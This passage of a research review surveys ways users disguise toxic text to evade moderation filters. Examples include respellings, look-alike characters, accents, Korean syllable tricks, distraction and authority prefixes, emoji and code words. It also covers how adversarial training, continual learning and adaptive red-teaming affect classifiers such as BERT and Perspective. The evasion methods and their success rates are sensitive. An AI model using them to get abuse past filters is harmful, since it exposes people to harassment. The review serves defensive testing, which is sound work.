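| ANTHRO | Looks up human spellings | 55.7% | 82.4% (266 of 323) |

ANTHRO's share is high partly because it only returns spellings that people have written. Yet 44% of those spellings did not appear in the 34 million news comments. Even a huge sample from one kind of site therefore misses many spellings used elsewhere, and these may include some of the TextBugger variants that were missing from the comments.

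Rare edits can still be harmful. Hardly anyone writes VIPER's accented letters, but in the same study they got at least 99% of texts past classifiers based on RoBERTa, a language model that keeps accents. They succeeded at most 13% of the time against BERT, which strips accents. Someone probing a filter that keeps accents would therefore have good reason to start using them. A dataset containing only spellings people have used in the past would barely test for this, so it needs generated examples as well.

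### From a dictionary to a labelled test

Testing a toxicity filter requires whole messages with labels, so a dictionary of respelled words is not enough. *NoisyHate* builds these messages by putting spellings from ANTHRO into toxic comments from a news-site platform. It respells only the word in each comment that most affected a BERT classifier's score.

The dataset has five types of edit: repeated letters ("stuppppid"), missing letters ("stupd"), special characters ("st*pid"), mixed capitals ("sTuPId"), and capitals that spell out a second word ("repubLIEcans"). Repeated letters dominated ANTHRO's results, so the researchers drew more of the rarer types. This gives each type enough examples, but the mix doesn't reflect how often people use each type.

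The first version had 2,120 sentences. Five crowd workers compared each one with the original and had to click on the altered word before rating it. The researchers dropped the sentences where workers failed to find the word, leaving 1,707, and then those with poor ratings, leaving 1,339. Workers accepted 88.8% of the edits that spelled out a second word but rejected over 30% of those with missing letters or special characters. "Human-written" therefore describes only the respelled words, which people had used somewhere but which didn't always suit the sentences a program put them in.

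At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% of the respelled ones. Of the filters tested, it had the lowest recall on the originals but the highest on the respelled versions, where the next-best filter caught 55.7%.

Ye and colleagues also show how quickly individual examples go out of date. When they rescored the University of Washington's climate comment with "idiiot" in 2022, Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 88%, up from 20% in 2017. But Perspective still missed one in three of the *NoisyHate* sentences.

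### Edits that exist in only one language

Translating an English dataset would leave out edits that depend on another language's sounds and script. Which words sound alike can even depend on the reader's dialect. Wang and colleagues note that the words for "nine" and "dog" sound alike in Cantonese but not in Mandarin.

Many perturbations are specific to Korean. Korean writing groups letters into square blocks, one per syllable, and a block may end in a consonant. Moving that consonant into the next block changes the spelling but not the sound, so 할아버지 ("grandfather") becomes 하라버지. Writers can also swap blocks that look alike, turning 멍멍이 ("doggy") into 댕댕이.

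*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents KOTOX, a dataset built from such tricks. Experts in Korean linguistics studied disguised text from sites such as Agoda, Google Maps and Booking.com, and sorted the edits into five categories: sound, appearance, switching between scripts, rearranged syllables or spacing, and added symbols. The team then disguised 2,294 pairs of sentences, one toxic and one neutral, three times each, using two, three and four categories of edit, which produced 6,882 items.

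Unlike many of the English collections, KOTOX systematically varies the number of edits and disguises the neutral sentence in the same way as the toxic one.

A multilingual classifier trained on the plain Korean sentences had an F1 score of 95 on plain text but 54 on disguised text. Training on KOTOX raised its score on disguised text to 90 without lowering its score on plain text. The test sentences were disguised using the same rules as the training sentences, so this mainly shows that the classifier can learn those rules.

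To check that people can read the disguised text, Lee and colleagues also had three native speakers restore 500 sentences to normal spelling. Their versions scored 82 out of 100 on chrF, a measure of how closely the characters match the original. The language model Qwen2.5, after training on KOTOX, scored 36. On 144 real disguised reviews, the same model scored 22, up from 11 before training. The rules evidently capture some of the ways people disguise Korean, but the real reviews were much harder for this model. People who write abuse may also favour different edits from people who write reviews.

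### Families that nobody has used yet

One objection is that no dataset can be complete, because researchers learn of a new family only after someone has used it. The history of these datasets partly supports this. Wang and colleagues found earlier research on only five of their eleven relations, though people were already using all eleven. They had looked only at text, so their list did not include screenshots until the follow-up study. They accept that their rules could go out of date, and propose repeating the process of studying messages and writing new relations.

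But researchers don't always have to wait for users to adopt an edit before testing it. They tested VIPER's accents, for example, when almost nobody was using that family of edits. Most known edits work by preserving something readers rely on, such as a word's sound or shape, so researchers can look for changes that would preserve it in any language or script. The Korean categories of sound and appearance correspond closely to relations in *MTTM*, though the individual edits differ.

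The objection is strongest for code words. A tester could not have used a rule about spelling or sound to get from "protest" to "music festival", because the code depended on a joke that people shared at the time. A dataset can include code words as a family, and testers can invent some, but readers won't understand an invented code until it has spread. Results for this family are therefore little evidence of how a filter will handle new codes, even those that appear a month later.

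The objection rules out a dataset complete for all time, but a dataset can still be comprehensive for a stated scope. Its makers would have to state which languages, media, kinds of site and perturbation families it covers, and the date of its newest material. Within that scope, each family would need readable examples at several strengths and positions, alone and combined with other families, and harmless messages edited in the same way. The makers should also publish the rules that generate the examples, so a tester can generate new ones that no developer has trained on.

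Publishing human-made dictionaries is riskier because people can use them to evade filters. ANTHRO's developers withheld their full dictionary for this reason and offered access case by case. Restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the dictionary covers.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage has at least two meanings. It can be the share of known families that a dataset includes, or the share of real disguises that belong to the families it includes, and a dataset can do well on one and badly on the other. Six of the eleven relations in *MTTM* change individual characters, so a dataset with all six would cover 55% of the families. But *MTTM*'s shares imply about 144 uses of a disguise in the 121 messages, and only 52 of those uses, or 36%, changed individual characters.

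Testers can also estimate how much they have not yet seen. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, works from the types that appear exactly once in a sample:

chance that the next item is of a new type ≈ number of types seen once / number of items.

Only one of the eleven text relations appeared exactly once in about 144 uses, so the chance that the next disguise would be of a new kind was about 1/144, or 0.7%. In the picture study, seven of the 21 methods appeared exactly once in about 275 uses, which gives a chance of about 2.5%. By this measure, both lists were nearly complete for the sites and period they came from. The estimates can't cover disguises invented later, or those that the annotators mistook for harmless messages. A tester can check for drift by labelling a fresh sample every few months and counting the disguises that fit no known family.

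The amount of testing required is large but manageable. Covering eleven families at three strengths and three positions in two languages makes 198 cells. If a filter catches all of 59 independent messages in a cell, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such messages. Testing every cell this way takes 11,682 messages, and testing all 55 pairs of families takes another 58,410. The total of about 70,000 is much smaller than TaeBench, although collecting five human ratings per message would mean 350,000 judgements. The 5% limit is also not very strict, since at that miss rate a user with ten independent tries would get at least one message through 40% of the time.

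The overall miss rate also depends on how testers summarise the results. Google's filter missed about 50% of the edited abusive messages on a simple average over *MTTM*'s eleven relations, with the two kinds of extra character counted as one. Weighting each relation by how often people used it raises this to about 61%, and on the worst relation the filter missed 83.9%. The weighted figure is the best guide to ordinary traffic, at least while users' habits stay the same. The worst case matters more against someone probing the filter, who will look for the kind of edit that gets through. A report that gives the results and the number of messages for each cell, including the empty ones, lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

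### What the EU requires platforms to report

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires providers to publish yearly reports on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small firms are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

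The templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) require platforms to give accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system, such as each classifier, and to describe how they calculated them. Where possible, platforms should also describe how the figures vary between groups, such as demographic categories or types of product. The templates don't mention disguised text.

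*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for user content. Accuracy can be this high despite low recall when nearly all the content is harmless. The figures cover every kind of violation and medium, so they don't measure recall for toxic text specifically. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

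Whether these figures reflect disguised abuse depends on how each platform draws its sample. If people review a random selection of live posts, it will include disguised messages, but overall recall can be high even when the filter misses most of them. For example, if 8% of toxic messages are disguised, a filter that catches 90% of the plain ones and only 30% of the disguised ones still has a recall of about 85%. If a platform instead measures recall on an old fixed collection, disguised text may not be counted at all. To learn which kind of sample a platform used, readers would have to check its description of its method, for which the template allows 5,000 characters.

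## Does training on known perturbations protect against new ones?

Developers can also use a perturbation dataset to train a filter. Training on perturbed examples with their correct labels, called adversarial training, usually makes the filter much better at catching the same kinds of edit. But users can switch to other kinds, so developers also need to know how much the training helps with edits it did not cover.

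### An attack that needs only a word list

Kurita and colleagues compared adversarial training with a purpose-built defence in an early study of toxicity filters. They assumed that users can't see a filter's scores or inner workings but can download public comments labelled for toxicity. They trained a simple classifier that gives each word a weight on 1.8 million such comments, then kept the 50,000 words most strongly associated with toxicity, among which "idiot" ranked first and "stupid" fourth.

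A program then edited the listed words in the test comments in one of three ways, chosen at random. It shuffled a word's middle letters, put in look-alike letters from other alphabets, or replaced the word with a similarly spelled one. It also repeated stretches of harmless words at the end of the comment. The program never queried the filter it was meant to fool. The small panel of raters described earlier still found the edited comments about as toxic as the originals.

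Every classifier in the study lost at least a third of its recall. BERT's recall fell from 91.4% to 59.7% on the Jigsaw comments (60.4% in the paper's detailed results), and from 72.1% to 34.2% on OffensEval, a set of labelled tweets. A classifier that only weighs individual words fell further on the Jigsaw comments, from 82.2% to 34.4%.

### Adversarial training and a denoising model

For adversarial training, Kurita and colleagues applied the same kinds of edit to the training comments. They also tested a denoising model, a neural network that learns to restore edited words from their letters and the words around them. Context helps it tell an ordinary "duck" from one that stands in for a profanity. They perturbed 70% of the words in a large body of web text and comments, and trained the network to predict the originals. A toxicity classifier then took the network's internal representation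 of each comment as input.

Adversarial training requires developers to guess both how users will edit words and which words they will edit. With the denoising model, they need to guess only the kinds of edit, because the model learns to restore words in general. Kurita and colleagues consider this less demanding, since only a limited range of letter changes leaves a word readable.

| Recall on edited comments | Jigsaw, ordinary training | Jigsaw, adversarial training | OffensEval, ordinary training | OffensEval, adversarial training |
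|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.4% | 76.5% | 34.2% | 44.6% |
| Denoising model | 59.7% | 73.3% | 38.8% | 59.6% |
| Average of the two models' scores | 72.5% | 79.9% | 40.4% | 60.4% |

Adversarial training recovered about half of BERT's lost recall on the Jigsaw comments and about a quarter on the tweets. These gains are modest for a favourable test, in which the training and test comments had the same kinds of edit.

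The denoising model alone did not raise recall on the Jigsaw comments, although its scores separated toxic from harmless comments slightly better than BERT's did. Averaging the two models' scores appears to help a lot, but some of that gain came from flagging more comments of both kinds. Without adversarial training, the averaged scores gave much higher recall than BERT but about the same F1 score, which implies that precision fell from about 59% to about 50%. With adversarial training, both recall and F1 improved.

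Added harmless words remained a problem for the denoising model. When the program only added words to the Jigsaw comments, BERT's recall fell from 91.4% to 88.2%, while the denoising model's fell from 89.4% to 81.0%. Denoising doesn't help here because the added words are already spelled correctly, but that doesn't explain why the model did worse than BERT. Kurita and colleagues suspect a difference in design, since BERT compares all the words in a comment directly while the classifier on top of the denoising model processes them in sequence. They leave the question open. On the tweets, where the added stretches were shorter, the denoising model lost less recall than BERT.

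The study mixed its edits together, so it can't show whether training on one kind helps with another. It does cite earlier machine translation work by Belinkov and Bisk, who found in 2018 that training on artificial typing errors helped with similar artificial errors but not with the natural errors people make.

### Training on one family at a time

To measure how far protection carries over, a tester has to keep the families apart. Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, built a dataset called DynEscape for this purpose. They took equal numbers of toxic and harmless Jigsaw comments and edited them in nine ways:

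- Five families change individual characters by inserting symbols, repeating letters, swapping letters, removing letters or substituting look-alikes.
- Masking hides letters behind symbols, as in "i*iot".
- Abbreviation replaces words or phrases with initials or slang.
- Distraction puts random harmless words in front of the comment.
- Authority puts a self-introduction in front, such as "I am a scientist".

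Each family has 2,584 training texts and 1,294 test texts. Half are toxic, so chance accuracy is 50%. The researchers edited the harmless comments too. Three students rated how well 50 texts per family had kept their meaning, and the average score was 0.88 out of 1.

*ContiGuard*, a follow-up study by Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), reports the accuracy of nine existing detectors on these texts. Accuracy fell by between 14.4% and 35.8% relative to the unedited versions. Perspective dropped from 87.4% to 64.7%, losing about three fifths of its advantage over chance. ToxicBERT had the smallest drop, but it had scored only 72% on the unedited texts and so had less room to fall.

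These losses probably overstate the effect of a typical edit, because the researchers kept only edited texts that had fooled a detector such as Llama 3. Llama 3 scored 40% in the 2024 paper, a relative loss of 52%. This below-chance score is unsurprising if the researchers used Llama 3 to select the texts. The 2026 comparison does not include Llama 3.

The 2024 study then trained nine copies of BERT, each on one family, and tested every copy on all nine.

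| Trained on | Accuracy on that family | Average on the other eight | Best result on another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | 81% | 64% | 78% (masking) |
| Repeated letters | 84% | 50% | 51% (abbreviation) |
| Swapped letters | 86% | 59% | 80% (removed letters) |
| Removed letters | 85% | 68% | 81% (swapped letters) |
| Look-alikes | 81% | 59% | 68% (repeated letters) |
| Masking | 84% | 67% | 76% (repeated letters) |
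| Abbreviation | 80% | 66% | 80% (swapped letters) |
| Authority | 93% | 62% | 90% (distraction) |
| Distraction | 91% | 60% | 92% (authority) |

The detectors averaged 85% accuracy on the family of perturbations they were trained on and 62% on the others, which is about what Perspective and OpenAI's filter scored without any of this training. In 31 of the 72 pairings of different families, accuracy was below 55%. The detector trained on repeated letters scored almost exactly 50% on every other family, as it would if it gave nearly every text the same label.

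Protection did carry over between families that change the text in similar ways. Swapping and removing letters both leave a slightly misspelled word, and training on either gave about 80% accuracy on the other. Authority and distraction both put harmless text in front of an unchanged insult, so they are arguably one family. The direction of transfer can also matter. The detector trained on removed letters scored 80% on inserted symbols, but the one trained on inserted symbols scored only 62% on removed letters.

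The detectors' training was much narrower than a developer's would be, which probably exaggerates the failures. Each detector was trained on only 2,584 texts, all with the same kind of edit. The one trained on inserted symbols scored 50% on the authority texts, although the insults in them were spelled normally. OpenAI's filter scored 84% on the same texts. Developers normally add perturbed examples to a large set of ordinary comments, and a filter trained that way should do better whenever an edit leaves the insult intact.

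Users may be able to evade a filter by combining existing perturbation families rather than inventing a new one. The detector trained on repeated letters scored 84% on texts with repeated letters, but only 67–75% when the texts also contained inserted symbols, look-alikes, or swapped or removed letters.

Research on other kinds of filter has found similar limits. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a BERT spam filter on some edits and held others back. The protection, which the paper calls "class-bounded", extended to other changes to Latin letters but not to look-alikes from other scripts. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) examined attacks that plant a sentence in a text to steer a model's choice. Training on one template for such sentences cut the success rate of unfamiliar templates by 30 percentage points, but that of Unicode character edits by only about two. In both studies, as in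 DynEscape, training helped against new edits when they were similar to the ones used in training.

### How a filter forgets

If protection doesn't carry over, developers can still train on each new family as it appears. They could retrain the filter from scratch on everything collected so far, but it is cheaper to continue training the existing filter on the new examples. This approach is called continual learning, and in its plainest form it has a serious drawback:

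1. The developer trains a filter on texts with inserted symbols. Training adjusts the filter's internal weights to reduce its errors on those texts.
2. Users start repeating letters instead, so the developer continues training on texts with repeated letters alone.
3. Training now penalises only errors on repeated letters. It may change weights that had helped with inserted symbols, because nothing in the new examples holds them in place.
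4. Each later family can push the weights further away, and accuracy on the earliest families falls.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to replay selected old examples during later training. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (2025) applies this remedy to classifiers for harmful posts.

Forgetting is easy to measure. If a(i, j) is the accuracy on family i after the jth round of training, then

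forgetting of family i after n rounds = a(i, i) − a(i, n).

In the 2024 study, the detector's score on inserted symbols fell from 81% after the first round to 54%, close to chance, after the ninth. By then it scored 92% on the two families it was trained on last, authority and distraction, but only 54–67% on the other seven.

Kang and colleagues also followed individual messages through the rounds. One contained "don't be stupid" with some letters swapped. Their own continual-learning detector, which replayed old examples, detected it in the third round, when it trained on swapped letters, and kept detecting it through the seventh. It missed the message once training moved on to the authority texts.

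The total amount of forgetting is less certain. For the same order of families, plain sequential training ended with an average accuracy of 65.6% in the 2024 paper and 79.5% in the 2026 one. The later paper does not explain the difference, although several other methods have identical scores in both. In the later paper, plain sequential training averaged 78.3% over four orders, compared with 85.9% for training on all nine families together. Learning the families one at a time therefore lowers accuracy by about 8 points by the newer results and about 20 by the older ones.

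### What ContiGuard adds

ContiGuard is a BERT detector with three additions meant to help it learn new families without losing old ones.

The first uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write a note on each text, suggesting what the text might mean and which parts point to abuse. The detector converts the text and the note into numerical features and combines them. If the language model interprets both "id10t" and "i#dio!t" as "idiot", the detector gets the same hint for both spellings.

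The second addition is meant to make the detector rely on features that distinguish toxic from harmless text, rather than ones that only reflect the edit. A feature that pushes the scores for both labels in the same direction doesn't help the detector choose between them, so training pushes the detector towards a 50:50 prediction when it is given only such features. Training also requires the detector to give the right label after the sign of every feature is reversed, with the aim of making the boundary between the labels more robust.

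The third addition is a form of replay. ContiGuard stores a few representative texts from each earlier family and mixes them into the new training data. It also penalises any drift in the detector's features for those texts from their values before the update.

| Method | Average accuracy after the ninth round |
|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 78.3% |
| Best earlier continual-learning method | 81.0% |
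| ContiGuard without the language model's notes | 82.0% |
| ContiGuard without stored texts | 84.7% |
| ContiGuard without the training on distinguishing features | 85.7% |
| Training on all nine families together | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |

The order of the families mattered less for ContiGuard than for plain sequential training. Across orders, final accuracy ranged from 85.7% to 87.6% with ContiGuard and from 74.1% to 80.5% with plain sequential training.

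The notes contribute the most to ContiGuard's score. Without them, it scored about four points lower than a detector trained on all nine families together. That jointly trained detector had no notes, and Kang and colleagues do not report a version with them, so their results don't show that learning families one at a time can beat learning them together. The notes also don't replace training. GPT-4o-mini scored only 69.5% on the edited texts when it judged them directly.

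ContiGuard had trained on all nine families before the final test, so its 86.5% score measures how well it learns and remembers known families. The paper does not report its accuracy on each family just before it trained on that family, which would be a better measure of protection against new ones. The notes might help with a new family, since GPT-4o-mini may be able to read a spelling that the detector has never seen.

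### A check on human-written spellings

The researchers tested ContiGuard on one outside dataset, *NoisyHate*, which Ye and colleagues built from respellings that people had used online. The best earlier result on it was Perspective's 67.2%. Most of the continual-learning detectors trained on DynEscape beat that, and ContiGuard did best. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 80.1%, and ContiGuard did better even without calling the language model at test time. Without those calls, it can process about 220 texts a second, which makes it much more practical for a busy site.

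These results are encouraging because the detectors were trained on edits generated by a program and tested on spellings written by people. But most of the families were not new, since DynEscape covers three of the five in *NoisyHate*. A fourth, mixed capitals, has no effect on ContiGuard because its version of BERT converts all input to lower case. The check therefore mainly shows that training on generated edits can help with human-written examples of the same families. *NoisyHate* consists of toxic comments, so it can't be used to test whether the detectors would also flag harmless comments more often.

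ContiGuard did better on *NoisyHate* after training on 20–60% of DynEscape than after training on all of it. Kang and colleagues say this is because DynEscape's edits are more extreme than the ones people usually make. A detector that fits the generated edits too closely may do slightly worse on real ones.

### Why other retraining results look better

The single-family results seem to contradict the retraining experiments described earlier, largely because the two differ in which edits appear in both the training and the test data. In the retraining experiments, Zhu and colleagues cut a classifier's misses on TaeBench from 75% to 15%, and Wang and colleagues reduced the error-finding rates in *MTTM* to below 6%.

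| Experiment | Edits in training | Edits in the test | Any new families in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, TaeBench | 25 search recipes | The same 25 recipes | No |
| Wang and colleagues, *MTTM* | Failures from 11 relations | The same 11 relations | No |
| Lee and colleagues, KOTOX (Korean) | 17 rules | The same 17 rules | No |
| Kang and colleagues, single-family detectors | One family | The other eight families | Yes |
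| Kang and colleagues, ContiGuard's final test | Nine families in turn | The same nine families | No |

In the TaeBench, *MTTM* and KOTOX experiments, every test edit came from a family in the training data, so the reported improvements do not reflect accuracy on new families. In the single-family experiment, accuracy averaged 85% on known families and 62% on new ones. At those rates, overall accuracy would be about 80% if a fifth of the edits came from new families and 73% if half did.

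The experiments also differ in their training data. TaeBench added nearly 198,000 perturbed Jigsaw texts to a large set of ordinary comments, whereas each single-family detector trained on only 2,584 texts. A classifier trained on TaeBench might therefore handle a new family much better than those detectors did. The published test doesn't show whether it would, but the researchers could find out by withholding a family, such as every recipe that replaces words, retraining the classifier and testing it on those recipes.

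The Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues includes a milder test of this kind, with familiar edits but more of them per sentence. They trained HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive Reddit posts, on sentences disguised with two rules each and tested it on sentences disguised with four. Its F1 score was 66, compared with 63 after training on plain sentences and 68 after training on sentences with four rules. Training with two rules may have given some protection against four, but the differences in score are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

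Overlap of this kind is still common in 2026, though some developers now disclose it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a safety filter for Russian and English, trained on eight kinds of disguise. The developers kept the test messages out of the training data but withheld none of the eight kinds of disguise. Three of the six edits in the robustness test for *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, also appeared in its training. Its developers call the test "a partly closed loop" and say it does not establish safety against an adaptive attacker.

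Developers could avoid some of these gaps by training on every known family of perturbations, but this can make the filter worse at judging ordinary text. In Kurita and colleagues' study, BERT's F1 score on unedited Jigsaw comments fell only slightly, from 68.5 to 65.3. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports larger losses. Adding adversarial examples to the training data reduced accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments by 6.1 percentage points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, the same method raised accuracy on adversarial texts by 45 and 59 points. The right amount of this training evidently depends on the data, and developers have to test the filter on ordinary comments as well as disguised ones.

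### Updates that nobody responds to

Kang and colleagues describe the problem of users who keep inventing new disguises, but their experiment involved no users. The researchers chose the nine families and fixed the order in which each detector received them. Before training began, they selected texts that an existing detector had misclassified. They did not look for edits that the detector would miss after each update.

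The experiment also gives the defender 2,584 labelled training texts for each new family, whereas a site's operator would first have to notice the new disguise and then collect and label examples. ContiGuard still did well with a fifth of the training data, or about 517 texts per family, and needing fewer examples would shorten the delay. Until the filter is updated, however, its only protection against the new family is whatever carries over from training on older ones.

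Once the update is live, users can go back to an old way of disguising text, such as inserting symbols. In the 2024 results for plain sequential training, the detector after the ninth round was barely better than chance at judging text disguised this way.

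## What changes when the test adapts to the filter?

To find out how well a filter works after an update, a tester can have people or programs try to get past it again. They look for weaknesses in the updated filter instead of checking it against examples chosen in advance.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed "after a defense has been completely specified", by someone who uses knowledge of how the defence works. The attacker may do anything that the test's stated conditions allow. The paper is about image classifiers, but the definition applies equally well to toxicity filters. If developers change a filter in response to the results, they need a new attack designed for the changed version.

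Random testing can't replace testing that adapts to the filter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone looking for it may find it quickly.

### One attack for every text, or the best attack for each

Suppose a tester has a set A of attacks, such as different kinds of edit, and a set X of toxic texts. Let c(a(x)) be 1 if the filter still catches text x after attack a, and 0 if the text gets through. The tester can summarise the results in two ways:

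single-attack recall = min over a in A of [ mean over x in X of c(a(x)) ]

per-text recall = mean over x in X of [ min over a in A of c(a(x)) ]

Single-attack recall is the filter's lowest recall under any single attack. Per-text recall is the share of toxic texts that the filter catches under every attack, because the attacker can choose a different attack for each text. Athalye and colleagues recommend the per-text measure.

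The two can differ widely, as in this example with three attacks and four texts, all of which the filter catches when nobody has edited them:

| Text | Swapped letters | Added full stop | Look-alike character | Caught under every attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passes | caught | caught | no |
| 2 | caught | passes | caught | no |
| 3 | caught | caught | passes | no |
| 4 | caught | caught | caught | yes |
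| Recall | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Single-attack recall is 75%, because no single edit gets more than one of the four texts past the filter. Per-text recall is 25%, because a user who tries all three edits can get three of the texts through.

Per-text recall can never be higher than single-attack recall, since an attacker who can choose a different attack for each text could still use the same one every time. The per-text attack success rate is therefore at least that of the best single attack, and it is at most the sum of the rates for all the attacks. This range can be wide. In Wang and colleagues' *MTTM* experiments, the most effective edit got 38% of abusive messages past Baidu's filter. If every edit applied to the same messages, a user who chose the best one for each would have got at least 38% through, and the published rates are consistent with any figure from there up to 100%.

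Carlini and colleagues report that the result for the worst single attack is often very close to the per-text result. Their experience is mainly with image classifiers, and the gap may be larger for text if each family of edits works on different messages. A tester who has kept the individual results can calculate both figures without running more tests.

In an adaptive test, the tester adds attacks to A after studying how the filter behaves. A test that fixes A before the tester sees the filter isn't adaptive, even if it measures per-text recall. Each added attack can only lower per-text recall or leave it unchanged, so any test gives an upper limit on the filter's robustness. If A contained every permitted edit, per-text recall would be the share of texts for which the filter meets the robustness rule given earlier.

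### Crowdworkers against a classifier

No tester can list every permitted edit, but people can keep inventing new ones. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, had crowdworkers attack a toxicity classifier over several rounds:

1. The researchers trained a BERT classifier on the Jigsaw comments. It had an F1 score of 83.4 on ordinary test comments.
2. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive and tried to get the classifier to mark them as safe. They saw only its verdict. They could earn five points per round and had two tries for each point.
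3. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages and retrained the classifier with them.
4. The crowdworkers attacked again. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of messages that got through fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then 18.3%.

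Two tries gave the workers little chance to learn from a failure. If each try in the third round had an independent 18.3% chance of success, a worker would win a point 1 − 0.817² = 33% of the time and average about 1.7 points. The actual average was 1.6, and the calculation is equally close for the first two rounds. Second tries therefore seem to have worked no better than first ones, and a user who kept trying might have done better.

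The workers mostly beat the classifier by changing what they said, not how they spelled it. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the offensive messages that other workers wrote without a classifier to beat, compared with 2.6% of the messages that beat the classifier in the first round and 1.2% in the third. The messages that beat the classifier also used more figurative language and more often contained "not". Because the workers wrote new messages instead of editing existing ones, the experiment doesn't measure how well the classifier handles perturbations. But it suggests that people who can choose their methods freely will use many that a dataset of altered spellings leaves out.

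In a further round, the workers continued a conversation between two people, where a sentence that is harmless on its own can be an insult. For example, when one speaker said they loved to read, the other replied that reading the menu didn't count. The classifier from the third round now let 76.8% of messages through, slightly more than the original classifier had in the first round. The workers' average score rose to only 2.89, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, since two tries at 76.8% would earn about 4.7 points. Still, both figures show that the task had become easier again.

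Retraining also led to more false alarms. On ordinary Jigsaw comments, the classifier's recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1% by the third round, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, so about 29 of every 100 comments it flagged were harmless, up from 15. A classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages kept a precision of 82.2%. The extra false alarms therefore came from training on the adversarial messages, which were all offensive. One-sided training on TaeBench had similarly taught classifiers to flag harmless edited texts.

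### Four rounds with trained annotators

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, reduced this problem by having annotators write harmless texts too. Their 20 trained annotators tried to make a hate speech classifier err in either direction. From the second round on, half the entries were small edits that reversed the correct label, for example by turning an attack on an ethnic group into criticism of the local council. Over four rounds, the team collected 41,255 entries, of which 54% were hateful.

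The classifier was first trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets, yet annotators fooled it with 54.7% of their first-round entries. After retraining, the rate fell to 34.3%, then 27.8%, then 27.7%. The instructions also changed. In the second round, annotators received a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and in the last two they based their entries on hateful posts they had found online. Vidgen and colleagues think the falling rate understates the classifier's improvement because the annotators were becoming more skilled.

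The classifier's accuracy on HateCheck, the fixed set of handwritten tests, rose from 60% before the first round to 95% before the fourth. But the list of weaknesses overlapped with those that HateCheck tests, and Vidgen and colleagues found 21 entries that matched HateCheck sentences when they ignored capitals and punctuation.

A classifier scored 95% on HateCheck, but annotators then fooled it with 27.7% of their fourth-round entries. If each entry independently had a 27.7% chance of fooling the classifier, someone writing five entries would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. HateCheck tests only for known weaknesses, whereas the annotators could look for anything the classifier still got wrong.

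Some of those errors may be disagreements about the label. Annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on the original entries was 0.82 in the second round but only 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. Experts reviewed the disputed entries, but people looking for difficult cases tend to find ones that other people also find difficult.

### A new family after four rounds

In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) continued the experiment with emoji. An emoji can replace the name of a group or a violent verb, or make a neutral sentence insulting. The researchers started from the best available text-only model, which another team had trained on all four rounds of the earlier data. Ten annotators then tried to fool it with emoji over three weekly rounds, producing 5,912 entries, half of them edits that reversed the label.

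The text-only model had an F1 score of 0.85 on the earlier text entries but only 0.49 on the new emoji entries. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because annotators wrote the first round of emoji entries specifically to fool the model. But the model also did badly on a separate set of handwritten sentences. It classified 33% of the hateful sentences correctly when an emoji replaced the name of the group, and only 3% when emoji replaced both the group and another key word.

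One round of retraining, with about 2,000 emoji entries, raised F1 on the emoji entries to 0.77, while the score on text stayed at about 0.84. Two more rounds brought no further gain. Retraining on a few thousand well-chosen examples can therefore fix much of a weakness once someone has found it. Before this retraining, the model had been trained on more than 40,000 entries that annotators wrote in the text rounds, and it could still barely handle some uses of emoji.

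The fooling rate declined more slowly in a German project. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) describes four rounds of data collection, each using a different method to help annotators find new kinds of example. Training on the resulting 10,996 entries raised the classifier's F1 score by 18 to 20 percentage points on entries from the project and on the German version of HateCheck.

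| Share of entries that fooled the classifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | After a new method became available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | – | 76.8% (conversations) |
| Vidgen and colleagues | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% | over 60% (emoji, Kirk and colleagues) |
| Goldzycher and colleagues (free entries only) | 41.3% | 34.5% | – | 31.3% | – |

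The rates are not comparable between studies because Dinan and colleagues counted only offensive messages that got through, while the others also counted harmless texts that the classifier flagged. Within each study, however, people found the retrained classifier harder to fool. When they could use conversations or emoji, their success rate returned to about its original level or higher. A falling rate may therefore mean only that the testers have used up the methods available to them.

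*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) cites experiments in which training on examples that people wrote to fool a model did not necessarily improve its performance or robustness. The toxicity studies are more encouraging, but much of their evidence comes from test entries written by the same teams.

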